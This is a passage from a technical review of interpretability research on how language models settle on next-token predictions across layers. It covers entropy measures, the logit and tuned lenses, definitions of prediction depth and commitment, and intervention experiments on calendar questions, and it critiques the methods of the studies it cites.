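Entropy in later tokens also depends on plans made earlier. An instruct model asked to "think of a food" usually settles on a topic before writing, a commitment across tokens rather than layers. Asvin G. and Lindsey disrupted this commitment by starting the model's answer with an opening such as "Haggis is". They compared the result with the same opening after the prompt "Describe haggis". In all eight subject areas, the instruct model's entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the general prompt, where the opening was likely to conflict with the model's own choice. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because it had not settled on a topic and the opening narrowed the options.

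The instruct model could also report that someone had inserted the opening, but it seems to do so through a different mechanism. In five subject areas, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored attention information for the general prompt with that for the matching specific prompt, which made the opening fit the request. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They then split the effect of this replacement into a part inside the space of the entropy and surprise centroids, which left the verdict unchanged, and a part outside it, which reproduced the full effect. The model therefore doesn't appear to use these entropy or surprise signals when it reports on its own text.

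*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models, too, can distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text better than chance, though they sometimes rely on superficial cues such as formatting.

### How far a hidden state can move

Entropy doesn't show how easily a distribution would change if the hidden state were slightly different. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, proposed a measure of this, the Token Constraint Bound. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *How Stable is the Next Token?*

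The derivation starts from the last hidden state h and the logits z = Wh, where W is the unembedding matrix. (This leaves out the final normalisation, so h is best understood as the normalised state.) A small change Δh alters the probabilities by approximately J Δh, where J is the matrix of derivatives of every probability with respect to every component of h. The length of the change in the probabilities is at most the size of J times the length of Δh. To keep that change below a tolerance ε, it is enough to keep Δh shorter than

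δ = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² |wᵢ − μ|² ).

Here wᵢ is token i's row in the unembedding matrix, and μ is the average of all rows, weighted by each token's probability. A larger δ means a more stable distribution. Two predictions with the same probabilities, and so the same entropy, can have different values of δ if the rows of the likely tokens are closer together in one than in the other.

Although Liu and colleagues present δ as a safety margin for the leading token, the formula limits the change in the whole distribution. The distance at which the top two tokens tie is a different quantity, (z₁ − z₂) / |w₁ − w₂|. For a distribution with only two tokens, whose rows are one unit apart, and ε = 1, the two measures are:

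| Probability of the top token | Token Constraint Bound | Distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 4.6 |

At 0.5, the slightest change can put either token ahead, yet δ is well above zero. Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 throughout, which is far too large for the linear approximation, since no two probability distributions can be more than about 1.41 apart on this measure. The values of δ are therefore useful only for comparison.

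The bound is also large for very flat distributions, because each probability is so small that it can hardly change in absolute terms. With N equally likely tokens whose rows are all at distance R from their average, δ = ε√N / R, so for 100 tokens δ is ten times ε / R. In Llama-3.1-8B, δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of choices across 309 varied prompts. (The study calculated this number as 1 / Σ pᵢ², which corresponds to collision entropy.) On ordinary prompts, the bound therefore adds little to a measure of spread, and its larger values for uncertain predictions make them appear more stable. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, δ had a correlation of only 0.08 with the effective number of choices, but 0.62 with the logit gap between the top two tokens.

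To test the role of geometry, Liu and colleagues held the probabilities fixed and moved the rows of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's row, or away from it by the same amount. For 90% of prompts, δ was highest when the rows were close together and lowest when they were spread out, as expected. The test mainly checks the formula, since changing the rows in a working model would also change the probabilities.

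The prompt experiments by Liu and colleagues are closer to practical use. Prompts revised to raise both accuracy and δ had an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for prompts selected by perplexity, a measure based on the probability of the target answer. Under small changes such as rewording, worst-case accuracy was 65% for the revised prompts and 40% for those selected by perplexity. This is the best evidence that δ provides information that probabilities don't, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and a modest number of questions.

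A stable prediction can still be wrong. One school arithmetic problem asks how many branches Felix trimmed per tree. The model always answered the original wording correctly, with a δ of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week cut accuracy to zero and raised δ to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, δ reached 49,450, and the answers were still wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that standard confidence scores would miss such failures. But the effective number of choices also fell across these three cases, from 1.54 to 1.04 to 1.00, so both measures indicated confidence in a wrong answer.

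### A direction for ambiguity

Entropy also doesn't identify the alternatives the model is torn between. A near tie between two tokens can have large consequences even when the words look interchangeable. In one chess example, Qwen2.5-32B recommended a pawn move after it began "Let's analyze the position", and a knight move when the next word was changed from "position" to "step". Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, built a measure of such ties that has a direction as well as a size:

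A = 4 z ∧ (p₁v₁) ∧ (p₂v₂).

Here z is the last hidden state, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two tokens, and v₁ and v₂ are those tokens' embedding vectors. The size of the three vectors' wedge product (∧) is the volume of the slanted box they form. The volume is large when the vectors point in different directions and the two probabilities are similar. The factor 4p₁p₂ is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and close to zero when the model is nearly certain.

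The orientation of the box defines a set of small rotations. If z moves by a small step μ, the corresponding rotation is

A(μ) = 4p₁p₂ [ (μ · v₂)(z ∧ v₁) − (μ · v₁)(z ∧ v₂) ],

where z ∧ v₁ stands for a rotation in the plane of z and v₁. Modenbach imagines moving z around a tiny closed loop and applying the rotations along the way to a hidden state y from a middle layer. After the loop, z is back where it started, but y usually isn't. If H is the combined rotation, the difference

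q = Hy − y

is the directed measure of uncertainty.

The tests used chess reasoning by two instruct models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Modenbach collected 4,000 points at which replacing the top token with the runner-up changed the recommended move. He trained 737 linear probes to decode facts about the board from a middle layer, such as whether the player has a knight on f3, and then measured how closely q aligned with each probe's direction. In Qwen, the q vectors included two distinct groups, one aligned mostly with probes for the d-file and the other with probes for the a- or f-file.

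Modenbach also compared q for the two possible continuations. In Qwen, the difference in q aligned more strongly with probes for more valuable pieces, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between alignment and piece value. In Mistral, the alignment was weaker for more valuable pieces, with a correlation of −0.90. This reversal does not replicate the original pattern, although Modenbach treats the relationship as similar. Each correlation also rests on only five kinds of piece, because the king has no standard value. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, ten give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so chance alone would produce such a result 8% of the time, not the reported 3.7%.

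The grouping of q vectors has somewhat better support. Two summary dimensions captured about 53% of their variation, compared with about 35% when random rotations of the same size replaced H. The random rotations are a weak control because they can send y anywhere, while the formula confines every q to the space spanned by z, v₁ and v₂. Rotating z directly onto one of the two token vectors is a fairer comparison because it stays within that space. With that rotation, two summary dimensions captured only 31% of the variation, and no groups were visible.

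At all 4,000 points, the choice of token changed the move, so the experiment can't show whether q distinguishes important ties from harmless ones. Modenbach also calculated q from stored hidden states without feeding it back into either model. Even if q aligns with the model's representation of the board, nobody has yet tested whether changing a hidden state along q would change the move.

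## Reading predictions at intermediate layers and defining commitment

Curvature and the entropy curves give some information about how spread out a prediction will be, but they don't identify the tokens involved. To find the layer at which a model's prediction settles on a token, researchers decode intermediate hidden states into next-token distributions, usually with the logit lens or the tuned lens. The two lenses can produce quite different distributions for the same layer, so any claim about when a model commits depends on the lens as well as on the definition of commitment.

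### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The method takes the hidden state h(ℓ) after layer ℓ and puts it into the model's own output formula in place of the last hidden state:

q(ℓ) = softmax(W_U Norm(h(ℓ))).

The lens outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary and requires no training. The last hidden state equals h(ℓ) plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. After the last layer there are no more additions, so q is the model's actual output.

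The post applied the lens to GPT-2 XL. The first layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and the layers after those gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Some predictions appeared very late. In a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 only had to copy the second "plasma" and predicted it correctly, but the word did not become the top guess until the last few layers.

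The output formula was never meant for intermediate states, but it may work on them for two reasons. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a layer that does little leaves the state in the same form. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither fact guarantees that the lens will work. According to the post, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, and the lens would then return nonsense.

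### Artefacts of the logit lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens works much less well on some other models. On one passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. After "please", for example, the lens would return "please" instead of a word that might follow it. This is probably because the state at those layers still contains much of the token's starting vector. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens tends to decode a token's starting vector as that same token. GPT-2 also shares its matrix, but its first layer moves the state far from the input.

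The lens can also favour some tokens systematically. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions over many positions, did the same for the model's final distributions, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model produces one-sixteenth of the probability they should have, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits.

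A bias this large rules out interpreting the sequence of decoded distributions as a record of a model updating its beliefs. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict that the neglected tokens will gain probability by the last layer.

Predictions at intermediate layers are hard to read partly because the format of the hidden states changes with depth. A few components can have very large variance at some layers and not at others, and the overall pattern of variation drifts, often with a sharp change at the end. Suppose token A has the unembedding row (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and a middle layer stores its information with the two axes swapped. The state (1, 3) then decodes to B, even though the later layers will swap the axes back and output A.

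### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, called a translator, which consists of a matrix A(ℓ) and a vector b(ℓ):

q(ℓ) = softmax(W_U Norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two axes would turn (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the lens would correctly return A. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the translator as a remedy for states that layers have rotated, shifted or stretched. Belrose and colleagues train it as follows:

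1. Run the model on ordinary text with its weights frozen. At each position, store the hidden state after layer ℓ and the final next-token distribution p.
2. Pass the hidden state through the translator and the output formula to get q(ℓ).
3. Compute the KL divergence Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero only if the two distributions are equal.
4. Adjust A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to reduce its average, and repeat with new text. Each layer gets its own translator.

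The translator starts as the identity, so before training, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 XL, one translator has about 2.6 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for a new unembedding matrix.

The lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution rather than the actual next token in the text, since a lens trained on actual next tokens could learn facts about language that the model itself doesn't use. The lens had much less vocabulary bias than the logit lens, and its decoded predictions were closer to the model's final ones. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna directly.

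The tuned lens and the logit lens give opposite pictures of early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) grouped the top decoded tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. Under the tuned lens, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of the final predictions. Under the logit lens, most top guesses in the early layers came from outside the 1,000 most common tokens.

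Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context arrives. However, a translator that learned nothing from the hidden state would produce a similar result, because it would do best by outputting the average of the final distributions, in which common tokens lead. The early guesses might therefore come from the lens rather than the model. But when they retrained the lens with the token "the" contributing 1,000 times less to the loss, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This suggests that the hidden states themselves lean towards common tokens, at least in part.

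### What a lens can show about the model

A decoded token is information that someone can recover from a hidden state. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden states, by fixing that component at its average value, and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model, so the lens doesn't seem to rely on features the model doesn't use. The test doesn't show that the model has already formed a prediction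 at layer 18, because the later layers may still combine those features in other ways.

Gupta and colleagues compared the lens with the model's behaviour more directly. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch happened close to the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above all other tokens. The two layers did not match in Llama3-8B, where the lens also gave high ranks to related but invalid answers such as "neutral".

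The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is a more serious problem for measuring commitment. It makes the best guess that a linear correction allows, so the right token may appear before the model has done the computation that selects it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. They also describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained translator with the average derivative of the final hidden states with respect to the intermediate one. It is meant to show which tokens a state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It is noisy in the early layers and returns the model's output in the last ones.

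A lens as powerful as the remaining layers, with access to the states at all positions, would decode the final token at every depth, so every prediction would appear settled from the start. This is the determinism objection again, applied to commitment. The layer of commitment therefore always depends on the lens, and the difference between lenses can be large. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". The relevant components become readable only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens.

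Other methods can detect information at earlier layers than either lens shows it as a word. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also handles audio and images, a probe for a given emotion reached its full accuracy at layer 20, but a word for that emotion typically first entered the logit lens's top 50 at layer 23.

### Entropy profiles

A researcher can also compute the entropy of the decoded distribution after every layer, instead of following one token. Ali and colleagues call the resulting sequence H(1), H(2), …, H(L) an entropy profile, and their method Entropy-Lens. They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token (expansion), and a fall as the model removing candidates (pruning).

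This interpretation needs support, because entropy can change while the set of serious candidates stays the same. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.65 and 0.35, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.93 bits, but the top token still covers at least 60% of the probability, so Ali and colleagues would count one candidate both times. In practice, entropy and the number of candidates mostly move together, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 between their changes. Neighbouring layers also shared many candidates, which makes it more reasonable to speak of adding to a set or pruning it.

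Ali and colleagues compared how entropy changes across the layers of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. In the GPT models, entropy falls roughly steadily. In the Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long, high plateau, and falls only near the final layers. The profiles grouped by family more than by size, and small and large models of one family had similar curves when layers were plotted as fractions of total depth.

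Entropy-Lens uses the plain logit lens, so its profiles inherit that lens's artefacts. The low entropy in the early layers of Llama models could mean that these models have narrowed their predictions to a few candidates, but it could also arise because the lens assigns high probability to the input token. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations.

The profiles carry information about what a model is doing, whatever their early values mean. A nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the profiles identified whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or summarising it, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. It separated right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74.

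Ali and colleagues also tried skipping the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to chance. Skipping rises was also more harmful than skipping falls in three of the four Gemma models, but less harmful in the 2-billion-parameter instruct model. Their control, skipping randomly chosen layers, is weak because it doesn't account for depth. Entropy in the Llama models starts low and then climbs, so the largest rise probably comes early, and damage to an early layer affects every layer after it. A better control would skip other layers at a similar depth.

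### Definitions of commitment

All the definitions in this part concern commitment across layers at one position, not across generated tokens. Two earlier lines of work describe a point after which the top candidate no longer changes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a saturation event. In its example, the candidates before an update are ranked cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear. The update moves "dog" from third place to first, where it stays until the last layer.

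Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) defined prediction depth for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. After each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar internal states. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final answer. Belrose and colleagues adapted the measure to language models by replacing the vote with the top token of the tuned lens.

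To validate prediction depth, the layer at which a model settles on its answer, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares it with how late in training Pythia-12B settled on its answer to each question. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two tasks, reaching −0.34 on one of them. The model tends to settle at later layers on questions that took it longer to learn, but a poor lens can hide or even reverse this relationship.

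Other studies use looser or stricter criteria:

- **First arrival at rank one.** Gupta and colleagues record the earliest layer at which the final token becomes the top candidate, even if it later loses the lead. They also record the last time it reaches the top, which is the prediction depth.
- **Flip rate.** This is the share of positions at which the top token after a given layer differs from the final one. It describes a layer across many positions, not a single prediction.
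- **Probability threshold.** The model counts as committed once its top token exceeds a chosen probability, such as 0.9. Some early-exit methods, which save computation by skipping the remaining layers, use a confidence rule of this kind.
- **Steepest change.** Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, average the rank of the eventual answer among the options of a multiple-choice question, and pick the layer at which this average improves most.

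The last definition always gives a layer, even if the model commits gradually or at different depths for different questions. On a set of science questions, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.04 just after this layer in Qwen3-4B, so nearly all answers were settled. In Llama-3.1-8B the average was 1.42, so a good many were not yet settled.

A token's measured probability also depends on which tokens it is compared with. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) found mostly weak correlations between prediction depth and error. When they track probabilities, they apply softmax to the answer labels alone. Suppose that at some layer, label A has a probability of 0.004 over the full vocabulary and labels B, C and D have 0.001 each. Softmax over the labels alone gives A 57%, even though some unrelated token may be far ahead in the full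 vocabulary.

The rest of the distribution can also change after the top token is fixed. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended saturation to lower ranks and found that in GPT-2 XL the second-ranked token tends to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on. The paper proposes that the model determines each rank in turn, as a separate task. But a weaker version of the same order appeared in GPT-2 XL with random weights, so training can't fully explain it. Gaps between neighbouring scores are usually widest at the top of a ranking, which alone would make the third and fourth tokens easier to swap than the first and second.

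Their definition requires a saturation event to happen before the last layer, and their experiments kept only tokens whose top candidate had settled within the first 85% of layers. Their results therefore leave out predictions that settle at the very end, which limits what they can show about late commitment.

### Different answers from one trajectory

Consider an invented model with eight layers that completes "The capital of Australia is". A lens gives these results:

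| Layer | Top token | Rank of "Canberra" | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 40 | 0.001 |
| 2 | Sydney | 4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Canberra | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Sydney | 2 | 0.35 |
| 5 | Canberra | 1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | Canberra | 1 | 0.62 |
| 7 | Canberra | 1 | 0.93 |
| 8 | Canberra | 1 | 0.88 |

"Canberra" is in the top 50 from layer 1 and first reaches rank one at layer 3. The prediction depth is 5, because "Sydney" ranks first again at layer 4. The model commits at layer 6 with a probability threshold of 0.5 and at layer 7 with a threshold of 0.9, although the probability drops below 0.9 again at the end.

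The flip rate counts this position as correct at layer 3 because the top token there matches the final one, so it understates how many predictions have not yet settled. At any layer, the share of positions that have not yet reached their prediction depth is at least the flip rate, and it is larger whenever some tokens lose the lead and regain it.

### Commitment and final entropy

Prediction depth depends only on which token leads at each layer, while final entropy depends only on the probabilities after the last one. Two invented predictions in a six-layer model show how far apart these quantities can be. Each cell gives the top token and its probability:

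| Layer | After "She opened the" | After "when people say" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | same (0.06) | that (0.10) |
| 2 | door (0.15) | it (0.20) |
| 3 | door (0.22) | it (0.35) |
| 4 | door (0.28) | that (0.40) |
| 5 | door (0.33) | that (0.60) |
| 6 | door (0.35) | plasma (0.95) |

In these two examples, the prediction that settles earlier is the less certain one. "Door" settles at layer 2 and ends with a probability of only 0.35. If 13 other tokens share the rest equally, the final entropy is 3.34 bits. "Plasma" takes the lead only at the last layer but ends with a probability of 0.95. If five other tokens, including "that", share the rest equally, the final entropy is 0.40 bits.

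The architecture allows this. If "plasma" had a probability of 0.10 after layer 5, the last layer would have to raise its logit by about 6.3 relative to the logit of "that". The last layer, like every other layer, adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector can be large.

A probability threshold would hide the difference. With a threshold of 0.5, "door" never counts as committed. If a researcher recorded such cases as committing at the last layer, uncertain predictions would appear to settle late because of the definition alone. A study of how commitment relates to confidence therefore needs a measure based on the ranking of the tokens, such as prediction depth.

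Even with such a measure, there is some reason to expect a connection. When two candidates end up with nearly equal probabilities, a small update in the last layers can swap their order, so the top choice should settle late more often in near ties than when one candidate leads by a wide margin. The strength of this tendency in real models depends on how much their last layers reorder the candidates, which researchers have to measure.

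## When and how predictions settle in the late layers

Two kinds of experiment measure how much of a prediction the late layers determine. Decoding studies use a lens to read a prediction from the hidden state after every layer, and record when the model's eventual output token becomes the top prediction. Intervention studies change a hidden state or remove a layer, and check how the model's output changes. Decoding studies give a result for every prediction, but the result depends on the lens. Interventions don't need a lens, but so far researchers have mostly tried them on a few tasks with simple answers.

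### How many predictions settle late

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to find the prediction depth of tokens generated by six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning or films. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the only base model, where 33% did. In gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 85% of tokens settled that late, and the median token settled 87% of the way through the network.

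The difference between the base model and the others may come partly from the text they generated. Hu always took the most probable token and used no chat format, a setup that often makes models repeat themselves. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 distinct tokens. It isn't obvious whether repetition makes tokens settle earlier or later. A repeated token should be easy to predict, but GPT-2 XL settled on the second "plasma" in the earlier example only in its last few layers.

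The choice of lens also affects the results. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the two lenses on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, using 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the top decoded token was the actual next token in the text. The last column gives the percentage at which the actual token first became the top token at that layer, according to the tuned lens.

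| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First in the lead (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 3.7 |
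| 12 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 3.0 |
| Never | | | 53.0 |

Over the last three layers, which make up the last quarter of the network, accuracy rises by 16.3 points with the logit lens (42% of the final accuracy) but by only 9.3 points with the tuned lens (24%). Hu's percentages would probably also be lower with a tuned lens, but these figures don't show by how much.

The table counts only correct predictions, so it doesn't show when the model settles on a token at the 61% of positions where GPT-2 Small's final top token is wrong. The last column records when the actual token first ranks top, but it may not stay there. The actual token ranks top at some layer at 47% of positions and at the end at only 39%, so at about 8% of positions a later layer displaced the right token after the lens had ranked it top.

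The layer at which a prediction settles varies a great deal from case to case. In Balogh's examples, after "Abraham", "Lincoln" leads from the first layer. In a sentence about the 1969 landing, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 11, and in one about the speed of light, "second" leads only from layer 12. On average, the tuned lens gains most between layers 8 and 10, at about 5.3 points per layer, and less in the last two layers.

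Balogh also measured the last feed-forward block separately. Unlike at earlier points, decoding the hidden state just before this block with the logit lens gives exactly the output the model would produce if the block were deleted. Balogh grouped positions by how many of seven commonly active neurons in the block were firing. All seven fired at 77,950 positions, mostly ones dominated by punctuation and function words. Even at these fairly predictable positions, the block moved the actual next token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. This changed whether the top guess was right in 14% of cases, not counting any changes from one wrong token to another.

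Some researchers define settling by the whole distribution instead of the top token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) records the layer at which the decoded distribution comes close enough to the final one, and interprets late settling as a sign that a token needs more computation. Its measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2,

where H is Shannon entropy. This measure and prediction depth can disagree in both directions. Going from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.95, 0.05) leaves the same token in front, but the divergence is 0.14 bits. Going from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the leader, but the divergence is below 0.001 bits. A late-settling token on this definition may only be one whose probability was still rising.

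### Early guesses and different kinds of words

Gupta and colleagues ran tuned-lens experiments on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Most of Pythia's top guesses after the first layer are very common tokens. The model replaces about 80% of these early guesses by the last layer. It almost always replaces a first-layer guess that isn't among the 1,000 most common tokens.

Gupta and colleagues sorted the models' predictions by part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached rank one at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached rank one early. The order was similar when they recorded the last time a token reached rank one instead of the first time.

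Part of this gap comes from the early preference for common tokens. If the lens gives "the" at most positions after layer 1, then every final "the" will seem to have settled at layer 1, whatever the context. This seems to happen often, since later layers overturn four out of five early guesses of a common token. So the fact that function words settle early doesn't show that the model had already used the context to predict them.

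The results on factual answers are harder to explain this way, because names are rarely among the most common tokens. For three-token answers that Pythia-6.9B got right, the first token reached rank one at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is after "New York". Correct single-token answers reached rank one at about layer 15, well before the first token of longer answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before starting it. Among wrong answers, however, longer ones did not need more layers than single tokens, so that explanation remains uncertain. The tendency for later tokens to settle sooner held up better.

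### Finding the options and choosing one

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can separate how a model finds the possible answers from how it picks one. Gupta and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and tracked the average rank of each valid option across the layers. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of Pythia-6.9B's layers. After that, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

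The evidence for this order comes from the tuned lens, but the patching experiment in the previous section independently supports part of it. In that experiment, moving a state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question changed the kind of answer only if the state came from a later layer. By that depth, the state at the answer position evidently determines which set of options the answer comes from, and the remaining layers don't switch to the set that fits the surrounding text.

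The experiment provides less evidence about when the model chooses within the set. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the answer was a sentiment label, but not whether it was the right label for the sentence that the state came from. Checking this at each layer would show when the choice becomes fixed. Until someone does, patching supports the claim that the model settles on the set of options first, but the claim that it chooses among them later rests on the lens.

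### Changing the answer to a calendar question

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, asked at which layers editing the question changes a model's answer, and at which layers editing the answer does. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main task used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". Twelve starting months and twelve intervals give 144 prompts, and each month is the right answer to twelve of them. To get a model's answer, they compared only the logits of the twelve months. Llama was right 95% of the time, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

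The input edit changes the hidden state of a word in the question. To turn May into June at a given layer, Haim and McNamee averaged the hidden states of "May" over the prompts that contain it, did the same for "June", and added the difference to the state of "May":

new h = h + (average for June − average for May).

If the edit works, the answer should move from September to October. They measured the effect as the change in the gap between the two logits,

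effect = [z(October) − z(September)] after − [z(October) − z(September)] before,

which is zero if nothing happened. The output edit works the same way, except that it changes the state of the last token, "is", where the model produces its answer. Here the vector is the difference between the average state in prompts that the model answers with October and in prompts that it answers with September.

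Input edits had a strong effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then stopped working. Output edits had little effect until about the same depth and a strong effect in the last third. The pattern held in all three models. It also held when Haim and McNamee edited the interval ("four") instead of the month, so the input edits can't have worked only because questions and answers both contain months. Two other tasks, on days of the week and on clock times, gave the same result.

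Later layers can use an edited "May" only if attention still carries information from that position to the last one, so the edit comes too late once the last position already has that information. The output edit uses a difference between averages at the same layer, which contains nothing useful about the answer until the model has computed it at the last position. Together, the two edits indicate that the answer reaches the last position about two thirds of the way through the layers.

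This is strong evidence of where the answer is, and it doesn't depend on a lens, but it is weaker evidence of when the model commits. A large enough vector can replace an answer that had already settled, so successful output edits in the last third don't show that the answer was still open there. The measure is also an average change in a logit gap, which can narrow without the answer changing.

### Angles between hidden states

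Haim and McNamee then tested which geometric property of the hidden states correlates with the prediction. They took 1,000 short passages (15 tokens) and 1,000 long ones (500 to 600 tokens) from Wikipedia, all ending in a full stop. At every layer, they measured the angle and the straight-line distance between the hidden states for each pair of passages, and correlated each measure with a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the pair's final next-token distributions. They did this at the final full stop and again at the fourth token from the end, which differs between passages.

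At the full stops, both the angle and the straight-line distance between the vectors gradually came to track the divergence as depth increased. At the differing tokens, the angle had no relation to the divergence in early layers but a clear positive one later, starting at about the depth where output edits begin to work. The distance at these tokens had no stable relation to the divergence at any depth. Distance depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them, so the lengths must vary for reasons that have little to do with the prediction.

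Some link between angle and output is unavoidable at the end of the network, because the final normalisation discards length and leaves only direction, so where the link begins is more informative. A larger angle doesn't always mean a larger change in output, since a small turn towards one token's row in the unembedding matrix can affect the output more than a large turn in an irrelevant direction. In passages with shuffled words, angles and divergences had no consistent relation.

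To test whether the model uses direction, Haim and McNamee repeated the calendar edits in two altered forms:

- The angle-only edit replaced the direction of a hidden state with the average direction for the target and kept the original length.
- The length-only edit kept the direction and rescaled the state to the average length for the target.

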